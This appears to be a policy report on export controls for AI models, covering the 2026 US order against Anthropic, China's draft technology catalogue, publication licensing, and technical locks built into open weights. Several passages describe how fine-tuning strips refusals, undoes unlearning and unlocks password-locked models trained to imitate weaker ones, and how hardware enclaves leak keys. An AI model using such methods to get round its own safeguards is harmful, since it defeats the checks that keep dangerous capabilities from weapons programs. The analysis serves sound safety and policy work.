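On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This was more workable, because a provider can admit a short list of known organisations much more easily than it can identify every foreigner among its users. The same method could in principle admit allied governments.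 Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but Cody also reports that Anthropic first agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may have reversed course because it got something it wanted.

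The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, another standard licence without limits on use, and advertised access without borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents this as a deliberate response. A large model takes much longer than a day to train, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. Still, customers who had just lost access to Fable 5 could download a model that no government could switch off.

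Lawyers doubted that the order was valid because the regulations control the release of technology, and a user of a hosted model never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of questions and answers as a release. Mayer Brown notes that BIS itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that a bill before Congress would give BIS the power to control such use.

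The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of the original's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, this reply is unconvincing because the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, but giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as an export.

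Sending someone the weights fits the legal definition much better. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving access to them is probably a release of technology. The regulations therefore apply most clearly to weights that a company keeps private and shares with selected foreigners, and no longer apply once the company publishes them.

### China's draft catalogue

The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so Chinese export law may matter more than American law for what the world can download. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Of the 40 proposed additions, 23 are in AI, including large models, agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters.

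China's draft export controls would ban some exports, including AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists among the banned exports the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence. Exporters would need a licence for restricted technologies, such as AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

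The controls are much more lenient towards open release. Xie and Huang (2026) report the commerce ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. A company that makes AI technology open-source would receive an automatic licence more or less when it applies. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers.

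Chinese companies could also go on selling access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even to models on the restricted list. They would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, though the ministry offers an automatic one for lower-risk cases, such as a company's own overseas cloud. The draft and the abandoned American rule handle the same routes in similar ways:

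| Route abroad | US control of January 2025 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private transfer of weights | Licence for the largest closed models, easier for low-risk countries | Licence for restricted technology, automatic in some cases |
| Open release | Exempt | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Outside the controls |
| Use over the internet | Not covered | Not covered |

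China's draft also favours some states over others. The ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A Chinese company could apply that preference when choosing which foreign governments to install a model for, but not when publishing weights. The ministry says the revision is not aimed at any country.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the proposed bans and licences have no force until a final catalogue takes effect. Until then, exporters must register before transferring any of the listed technologies. The ministry's question-and-answer sheet, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), gives three reasons for registration: to learn how much demand there is for such exports, to manage them better and to guard against potential risks. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)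 quotes an account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), published in October by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interprets the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open models. "Potential" seems right, because an automatic licence would not block any release. But companies would get used to telling the government before they publish, and the ministry could later turn the automatic licence into an ordinary one. That is plausible given a July Reuters report, cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

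### A licence before publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Computing power is an obvious candidate, and a rule that BIS (2026) issued in November extends the controls on advanced chips to remote use. The last chance to restrict the weights themselves is just before publication.

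To license publication, BIS could define the models it wanted to control by some technical measure and remove them from the exclusion for published material, as it did with the gun files. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, as a place to publish that definition. A developer planning an open release would then have to submit the model for testing and wait for an answer. Officials could refuse if they thought the model too useful to foreign weapons programs, and a refusal would work unless someone stole the weights.

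The official could not approve the release for Britain and refuse it for China. Approval sets the access term *a* from the first section to 1 for every state, and refusal leaves it at 0 for every state outside the company's own country. Limiting downloads to British users would turn the release back into a private transfer.

The official could give allied governments a head start by letting the developer share the weights with them privately and approving publication six months later. On the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, another American developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first. Mayer Brown notes that the company expected broader release within weeks. With open weights, the allies' head start would end on the day of publication. Its value depends on whether a weapons program can do something in those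 months that its rivals cannot quickly match.

A licence also binds only developers within the government's reach. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects a US ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because published weights spread around the world in minutes. Peng is right about models that are already public and about Chinese models. His objection is weaker for an unreleased American model, because refusing a licence keeps anyone from downloading it.

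An article in Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, argued that partial limits on access to open models would be porous, and that policymakers should judge the risk of each model and choose how to release it accordingly. A publication licence fits this approach, because the official can consider how dangerous the model is, and even count only the danger from adversaries, but must either approve or refuse publication for everyone.

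In the United States such a system would also face a constitutional challenge. Courts there are most suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it is published. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export rules on encryption source code were a prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes too far in concluding from such cases that restrictions on publishing code must meet the strictest constitutional test. The cases mostly concern source code, which people write and read, and in 2001 another appeals court applied a milder test to a program for unlocking DVDs because of what the program did.

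Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that no one wrote and no one can read. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Courts have long required such protections in film licensing, where the censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove the case there. An agency would struggle to meet these requirements for a model whose dangers take months of partly classified testing to assess.

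The US government has so far moved away from reviewing open releases. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for examining frontier models before release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open-weight models from American companies were exempt. Tech Policy Press argues that the review should include them and be backed by a ban on models that fail. The reported exemption means that the process covers hosted models, which their providers can switch off after release, but leaves out American open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

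## Restrictions built into the model itself

An official who licenses an open release has to approve it for every state or for none. Developers could remove this limit if they could build the restriction into the weights, so that the same download gave an allied laboratory more capability than it gave an adversary's. Researchers have tried two broad approaches. Selective methods give some holders of a model more capability than others, usually by requiring a secret key or withholding part of the model. Uniform methods weaken a dangerous capability for everyone.

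### Passwords and keys

The simplest restriction is to require a password in the prompt. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the user typed the right password. A developer who used this method would publish the whole model, including the hidden capability, and withhold only the password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this fails for open weights because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model on a small number of examples to show the hidden capability without the password.

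*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) also finds password locks inadequate. Fewer than 5% of attacks got past the locks it proposes, but these are designed for companies that sell extra features, such as coding, on hosted chatbots, whose users never hold the weights.

El Feghali and colleagues propose a key that rearranges the weights. Anyone can run the published model as it stands. An authorised user applies the key, which makes about 5% of the weights trade places between layers, and gets a second model made of the same numbers. The developer has to train both arrangements from the start, in two stages:

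1. Both arrangements learn from ordinary text, but the movable weights adjust only to the keyed arrangement. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely on the other 95%.
2. The movable weights then learn the private material through the keyed arrangement, while a penalty discourages changes in the public model.

The second stage minimises

error of the keyed model on private data + β × change in the public model's predictions,

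where a larger β protects the public model more strongly.

In one test, a model with 650 million weights learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement and showed no improvement in Spanish without the key. In another, a model with 180 million weights memorised 400 invented biographies, recalling all of them with the key and none without it. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half. Someone with 85% of the key could recover almost nothing.

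These are small models with harmless secrets, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure. They also found that training leaves traces that partly show which weights the key moves. A state laboratory could study those traces on its own computers for years, and the developer could not repair the lock on copies already published.

The key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph, so it would be easy to send to an ally but also easy for a spy to copy. One leaked key would unlock every copy of the model in the world. Because everyone with the same level of access would hold the same key, it would not reveal who leaked it.

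### Removable modules

A developer can instead delete part of a model before releasing it. The basic technique is gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. Training normally adjusts all of a model's weights. With gradient routing, texts on a chosen subject mainly or only adjust a reserved group of weights, which the developer then deletes.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter version on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Training on biology articles adjusted only the reserved weights. During training on articles known to be about something else, the reserved weights were switched off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes, because once the reserved weights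 specialise in biology, they also tend to absorb knowledge from biology articles that nobody labelled.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives sixteen combinations. They suggest deleting the hazardous modules before an open release. When they labelled only half of the training data, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With data filtering, the equivalent figure was 85%. Some of the remaining ability was probably general language skill, which no method should remove.

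Both of these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) adapt the idea to finished models. Many large models divide each layer into groups of weights called "experts", and a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. Jin and colleagues add eight new experts to every layer and train the model to move hazardous knowledge into them. They then remove the new experts and apply a light form of unlearning to what remains.

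They tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology on which guessing scores 25%. The full model scored 80.8% and the public version 32.4%. Putting the experts back restores the higher score, so the knowledge was in the part the developer keeps.

The public version is less durable than Jin and colleagues' main result suggests. They report that it scored only 42.8% after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, against 78.3% for the best conventional unlearning method. But they fine-tuned the model with the extra experts still attached and removed them afterwards, whereas someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts. Their test of fine-tuning the cut-down model directly is the better guide to an open release. It raised the score to 63.0%, even though they had taken the life-science material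 out of the training data.

Developers are beginning to use gradient routing on larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights, though the aim was to remove unwanted behaviour rather than weapons knowledge.

### Encrypted weights and approved hardware

A developer could also distribute encrypted weights that work only on particular chips. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with protected areas that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Such a processor proves its identity and the software it is running to a remote server. The server then sends the decryption key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The server could refuse keys to machines outside a list of allied countries, and it could require each machine to request the key again every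 month.

This gives the developer some of a hosted provider's powers over a model running on the customer's premises. But the customer cannot freely inspect or alter the weights, so the model is not open-weight in the usual sense. The protection also depends on hardware in the customer's own building. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. It requires physical access to the machine, which a state weapons laboratory would have. One successful attack would give the laboratory an ordinary copy of the weights that it could run anywhere.

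Cryptographers can also compute on numbers without decrypting them. This is far slower than ordinary computing, and if the weights are encrypted, the answers are too. Someone with the key has to decrypt each answer, which puts them in much the same position as a hosted provider.

### Joining an open release to a closed one

| Method | What the developer publishes | What it keeps back | Who holds the secret | What one leak does |
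|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | The whole model | The password | Developer and authorised users | Unlocks every copy, though fine-tuning can do so without a leak |
| Key that rearranges weights | All the weights, in their public order | The key | Developer and authorised users | Unlocks every copy |
| Removable module | The model without the module | The module | Developer and anyone it supplies | Restores the capability to every copy |
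| Encrypted weights | An unreadable file | The decryption key | Operator of the key server and approved chips | Yields a copy that runs on any hardware |

In every row, the restriction by state applies only to something that the developer has not published. The sum from the first section can be split to show this. Let *p* be the uplift a state's weapons program gets from the public copy, and *m* the extra uplift from the withheld part:

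D = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) + (w₁a₁m₁ + w₂a₂m₂ + …)

The first bracket has no access term because every state can get the public copy. The second bracket describes a closed release to chosen recipients, so the developer can set the access term *a* to 1 for Britain and 0 for China.

Sharing the closed module is like any other private transfer. American export rules, for example, treat knowingly handing over a decryption key much like handing over the technology it unlocks. A developer that hosts the full model keeps a provider's usual powers over allied users, but if it sends the module to an allied ministry, it gives up those powers and has to trust the ministry's security.

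In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel expect that some weights may in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes, which would be a closed release.

Selective methods can still save developers money and give the public a better model. A company could train a single model, publish a generally useful version, and reserve the virology module for a few vetted laboratories.

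### Refusals, unlearning and tamper resistance

Uniform methods restrict every user alike, so they don't require a list of friendly and hostile states. The most common is refusal training, which fine-tuning can undo, as the first section described. Özcan and colleagues count thousands of models on Hugging Face from which someone has deliberately stripped the safeguards. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to harmless tasks.

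Unlearning goes further and tries to erase the knowledge. A common version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a piece of text partway through the network. RMU adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − c·r‖² on hazardous text + α × ‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text.

Here *h* is the hidden state, *h₀* is its value before unlearning, *r* is a fixed random direction, and *c* and *α* are settings. The first term scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, and the second keeps its processing of other text unchanged.

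RMU's scrambling is easy to undo. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues used 13 million tokens of biology text to bring an RMU model back to the level of an ordinary one, while the model with its biology module removed took 92 million. Jin and colleagues restored most of what RMU had suppressed without using any biology text.

In tamper-resistant training, a developer simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model's weights to withstand them. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid the existing versions of these techniques. They left out the best-known one, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted attacks poorly and made the model less fluent.

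### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in August 2025 with the largest public experiment of its kind. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text, and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

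The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training phase. A milder version passed some of them to a second program, which classified their content as hazardous or not. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about weapons-related biology, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as any model with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. Adding false information about biological threats to the training data brought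 no clear benefit beyond filtering.

The experiment has important limits:

- The models were weak by the standards of their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models reached 50% on WMDP-Bio.
- The tests were multiple-choice questions and similar exercises on fairly harmless material, which stood in for real weapons knowledge.
- Filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in front of them. They did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer.
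- A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's processing of hazardous material and made it harder to use such passages. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors.

Rathi and Radford (2026) later made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The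 effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine and added active suppression to filtering. Ordinary training raises the probability the model assigns to each text in its training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, which lowered the probability of those texts. In a model with about a billion weights, this raised the amount of medical text needed to undo the protection from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, about twentyfold. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model, so suppression also seems to work better in larger models.

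Even 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as a few hundred journal articles. It is also far less than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer specialised questions, which probably takes more learning. The lower figure still suggests that a filter's apparent strength depends heavily on the test.

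### Why a state program is the hardest case

After filtering or unlearning, a user who wants the removed knowledge has to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are deliberately less dangerous than data on actual weapons. Someone working alone might be unable to assemble a dataset on actual weapons or to tell whether it was accurate.

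A state weapons program may already have suitable training data in decades of laboratory reports, and its scientists could correct the model's mistakes. It also wouldn't need to succeed at the first attempt, since nobody outside would see the failures. Roland and colleagues allowed their simulated attacker only about half a million tokens, to represent an adversary with limited resources. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could restore some of the missing knowledge, even in models trained on filtered data.

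The program might not need to retrain the model, because its staff could give the model the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find such documents with a search engine, the model probably adds little. That is less reassuring when the attacker is a state with a large secret archive. Its scientists already know the basic facts and would want help reading thousands of reports, comparing results and writing software. Filtering is designed to leave these general skills intact.

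The filtering experiments measured mostly factual knowledge, so they also cannot show how much tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting skill a filter would remove. Zhang reports that by August 2025 the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of human experts on a test of these skills.

The same restrictions therefore affect states differently. They probably withhold the most help from a government starting a weapons program with little data, and the least from one with long experience. A developer who filters a model mainly to hinder lone attackers may be making a good choice, but should not expect the same protection against an established state laboratory.

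### The cost to defensive research

Allied scientists who work on vaccines, detectors and treatments need much of the knowledge that filters remove. Roland and colleagues note that making vaccines and developing biological weapons draw on overlapping knowledge, and that it may be impossible to separate useful abilities cleanly from dangerous ones when they overlap substantially.

After Jin and colleagues removed the hazardous experts from Intern-S2, one of the three models they studied, it scored 68.2% on ordinary biology and health subjects, compared with 85.8% for a version that had only the light unlearning. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within about one percentage point of each other. Removing the experts would therefore make the model noticeably less useful to a vaccine laboratory, though it would still be a good assistant for a historian.

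Filters also remove harmless documents by mistake. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents at a setting where only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer could set it to discard less, but more dangerous material would get through. Filtering out words or phrases instead of whole documents eases this trade-off. Rathi and Radford used this method to remove as much of a model's medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to its ability in biology.

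Allied laboratories can restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model in the same ways an adversary can, by fine-tuning it on their own data or giving it documents to read. A large defence laboratory could probably do this. A university group or a small vaccine company might not have the data or the staff, so filtering could hinder its work more than it hinders a foreign weapons program.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way around this for hosted models. A provider could filter the model and then connect only trusted users to a separate database of dual-use knowledge. A government could also offer its allies such a database to use with a public model. It would have to guard the database as carefully as any other secret, because an adversary that stole it could use it with the same model.

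## Whether equal access forces a neutral threshold

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot choose which governments get them. Licences and download gates leave the file within reach of every government, and a lock inside the model protects only what the developer withholds. The first section set out a stronger claim, that a threshold for open release must therefore count uplift to every state's weapons program equally, whether the state is an ally or an adversary.

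### One decision for every state

Let u(s) be the uplift, in months of work saved, that the weapons program of state s would gain from a model. Let T(s) be the most uplift that the people who set the threshold will tolerate for that state. If they do not count a state's program, its T(s) is unlimited. The first section added all the gains together, but giving each state its own limit makes it easier to see how one state can decide the outcome for the rest.

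The provider of a hosted model can decide state by state. It serves state s if

u(s) ≤ T(s).

A publisher has only one decision, so it may release the model only if

u(s) ≤ T(s) for every s.

If the model would help even one state's weapons program by more than that state's limit, T(s), it can't be released to anyone. If it would help every program by the same amount, the lowest T(s) becomes the limit for everyone. If the gains differ, the state with the least room between its gain and its limit determines whether the model can be released.

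With three states, a host can choose among eight combinations of which states get the model. A publisher can choose only two of these, all or none, but this restriction does not change T(s) for any state.

A host that cannot tell its users apart may have to apply one threshold to everyone, as a publisher of open weights does. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic amounted to a T(s) of zero for every foreign country and no limit for the United States. Anthropic could not separate the two groups that evening, so the threshold of zero applied to Americans as well.

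Governments that supervise publishers face the same choice. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (August 2026), Cheung and Wang described China as moving toward three tiers. Developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. None of these tiers makes a model public in friendly countries only.

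### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are invented, and the limit is 6 months for every state that the threshold counts.

In the first example, a model would save an ally's program 1 month, an adversary's established program 2 months, and another adversary's new program 18 months. A host can serve the first two states and refuse the third. It might refuse the established adversary for other reasons, such as sanctions, but the threshold does not require it to. A publisher has to withhold the model from all three, including the ally, because the model would save the new program 18 months.

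The verdict is the same whether or not the threshold counts the ally, because the ally's 1 month is under the limit. Someone who saw only the publisher's refusal could not tell which kind of threshold the company used.

In the second example, the ally has a latent program, meaning laboratories and specialists that could produce weapons if its government decided to build them. The model would save this ally 10 months and no adversary more than 5. Under an adversary-only threshold, the publisher may release the model, because every adversary is below the 6-month limit and no limit applies to the ally. Under a neutral threshold, the ally's 10 months count too, so the publisher may not release it.

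| | Adversary-only threshold | Neutral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First example, host | Serves the ally and the established adversary | Serves the ally and the established adversary |
| First example, publisher | Withholds from all | Withholds from all |
| Second example, host | Serves everyone | Serves the adversaries and refuses the ally |
| Second example, publisher | Releases to all | Withholds from all |

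In the second example, the neutral host helps the adversaries and turns away the ally because it considers only how much each would gain. Few governments would accept that. A neutral publisher avoids this outcome because it has to treat them all alike.

The second example also shows that equal access does not by itself entail equal weighting. Every state can download the same file, yet the publisher applies a threshold that ignores allies, without contradiction. Similarly, a town can post only one speed limit on a road, but it can choose that limit by considering only lorries.

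If the neutral and adversary-only thresholds are both set at 6 months, they lead to different decisions only when at least one ally would gain more than 6 months and no adversary would. They lead to the same decision whenever the program that gains most belongs to an adversary. How often the choice matters therefore depends on how unequally states gain from the same weights. A neutral threshold rules out every release that an adversary-only threshold would, so adopting it can only make a developer more cautious.

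### When alliances change

Someone who accepts this result may still have practical reasons to count allies. The most familiar reason comes from nuclear policy, where American officials have argued since the 1960s about whether to let certain allies acquire nuclear weapons.

Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, quotes William Foster, who wrote in 1965, as head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that it was implausible "that proliferation could be controlled as selectively as we might like". Dalton adds that possession of nuclear weapons "is probably permanent, while friendships can be fickle". In the 1980s Washington overlooked Pakistan's weapons program because it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Pakistan's program later supplied technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. The Soviet Union had made a similar mistake by helping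 China toward the bomb before the two countries fell out and fought on their border in 1969. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, adds the case of Iran, which received American support for nuclear reactors until the 1979 revolution.

Weights are like nuclear weapons in one respect, since the supplier cannot take them back. To include this in the second example, let p be the probability that the ally becomes an adversary while the model still matters. One method is to count the ally's gain in proportion to that risk:

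counted gain = p × 10 months.

This exceeds the 6-month limit only if p is above 60%, and a government would be unlikely to call a country an ally if p were that high. If p is 10%, the counted gain is 1 month, so the release goes ahead.

Averaging may be the wrong method, because the ally will not become one-tenth hostile. It will either stay friendly or turn into an adversary that has gained 10 months. A more cautious government could limit the chance that any present or future adversary gains more than 6 months. If it accepts a chance of at most 5%, a single ally with a 10% risk of turning hostile blocks the release. The risk also grows with the number of allies. If ten allies would each gain 10 months and each has an independent 5% chance of turning hostile, the chance that at least one does is

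1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A host could serve the most reliable of the ten and refuse the others. A publisher takes the risk on all ten at once.

There is no good estimate of p. According to *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, an article from Georgetown University, the average alliance lasts about eleven years, but American alliances with NATO members, Japan and South Korea have lasted for decades. If alliances ended at a constant rate with an average life of eleven years, about 60% would end within a decade. With an average life of seventy years, about 13% would. Most countries that leave an alliance do not become enemies, so the risk of an ally becoming an enemy is lower than either figure. The changing-alliances argument is therefore weak if a government averages the risk, but quite strong if it has many capable allies and will accept only a small chance of disaster.

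Models also age much faster than bombs. A country that turned hostile in 2040 would have little use for weights published in 2026, because better ones would probably be available. It would still have anything its weapons program had built with the 2026 weights. The nuclear comparison therefore applies to an ally that uses the model to build weapons. If an ally's program stays latent, the 10 months lose their value as the model goes out of date.

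A former ally keeps what it learned from a hosted model, and if the weights are open, it can also keep using the model. Changing alliances are therefore a reason to count allies' uplift under either kind of release, and a stronger reason when the weights are open.

Adversaries can also become allies. In November 2025, Graefrath and Raymond argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons. They accept that it makes sense to oppose proliferation by adversaries and unreliable states, so their position is the nuclear equivalent of an adversary-only threshold. Yet Germany and Japan were at war with the United States in 1945. Over several decades, a list of adversaries is about as unreliable as a list of friends, which weakens the case for weighting adversaries and friends differently. Both lists are much more reliable over the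 two or three years in which a model is near the frontier.

### Allies that nobody can refuse later

An adversary-only threshold sets no limit on uplift to allies. American policy has rarely been that permissive. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) finds that the United States has often applied its measures against nuclear proliferation to "friend and foe alike", to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action. A government can therefore include allies' weapons programs in its threshold out of self-interest, without believing that all states deserve equal treatment.

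Dalton notes that Italy and Sweden considered building nuclear weapons but decided against it. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that perhaps 40 more countries could build them, including many American allies and partners. It credits their restraint partly to American security guarantees and partly to American pressure, and warns that Washington loses influence over each country that builds an arsenal.

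An ally can also start a crisis that its partners do not want. Dalton gives the example of South Korean president Yoon Suk-yeol, who sent drones over Pyongyang in 2024 to provoke a response that would let him declare martial law. Dalton thinks this could easily have started a conflict involving American troops, and would have been more dangerous if South Korea had been a nuclear power.

The United States has made exceptions for allies, however. It cooperates closely with Britain on nuclear weapons technology and shares nuclear planning with Britain and France. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help any state acquire biological weapons, so an exemption for allies would be harder to defend for a model that helps with pathogens than for one that helps with warheads.

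Open release makes an exemption for allies permanent. If an ally later starts a secret weapons program, no provider can cut off its laboratories' access to the model, so the government has to decide before release how much help from the model it would tolerate in the worst case.

The limit for allies does not have to match the limit for adversaries. In the second example, suppose the government will tolerate up to 12 months of uplift to the ally and 6 to any adversary. The ally gains 10 months, so the publisher may release the model. If the ally's limit were 8, the publisher would have to withhold it. Both limits count the ally's uplift, but less strictly than an adversary's. Losing any later chance to refuse an ally is a good reason to set some finite limit for allies, but not to set the same limit for every state.

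An ally's gain in weapons capability can also lead adversaries to expand theirs. The Federation of American Scientists describes a chain in which the American bomb led to the Soviet one, those two led to the British and French ones, and all four encouraged China, followed by India and then Pakistan. Dalton expects that if Japan or South Korea built nuclear weapons, North Korea would look for ways to offset them and China would probably expand its shorter-range nuclear forces.

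This can block a release even under an adversary-only threshold. Suppose an adversary in the second example gains 5 months directly, then responds to the ally's 10-month gain by putting more money and staff into its own program, which saves another 2 months. Its total gain is 7 months, which is over the limit even though the threshold doesn't count the ally's gain directly. This assumes that the ally uses the model to build weapons and that the adversary notices. A program that stays latent would probably provoke a smaller reaction, though Dalton warns that even the suspicion of a weapons program can lead other countries to attack it.

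### Copies outside any government

Terrorist groups and criminals can also download open weights. The publisher's rule therefore needs a limit for them, set close to zero because no government wants to give them appreciable help with weapons of mass destruction. This will often be the strictest limit. If a model would help a small group produce a dangerous virus, the developer has to withhold it, regardless of how much help the threshold allows for allies.

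Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this risk seriously in a July 2026 statement on open weights. His main example is biology, where he fears that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Defence against such an attack would take years even in the best case.

Neutral and adversary-only thresholds can lead to the same decision because of the threat from small groups, but they remain different rules. Some models might help an amateur very little but greatly help a well-equipped laboratory with trained staff. State-program thresholds exist for such models. The limit for small groups would not block their release, so the developer would still have to decide whether to count an ally's gain.

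Several authors want release decisions to ignore users' identities. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, by Claudia Wilson and Emmie Hine (Just Security, February 2025), proposes that developers, under independent oversight, limit models that could be used to design bioweapons to vetted researchers and publish less risky ones for everyone. Özcan and colleagues likewise want how open a model is to depend on its demonstrated safety.

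These proposals are neutral about who may download a model, but they leave open whether an ally's weapons program is one of the dangers to assess. A reviewer could follow either proposal and consider only terrorists and hostile states. Wilson and Hine expect the danger to vary between users, because China may already have powerful closed models while smaller actors depend more on open ones.

Amodei supports both neutral and selective rules. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from. But he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, because his greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than any in the United States. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its armed forces, so a rule about open release would not apply to it. A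 government can therefore apply one standard to the release of models and still favor its allies in access to hardware.

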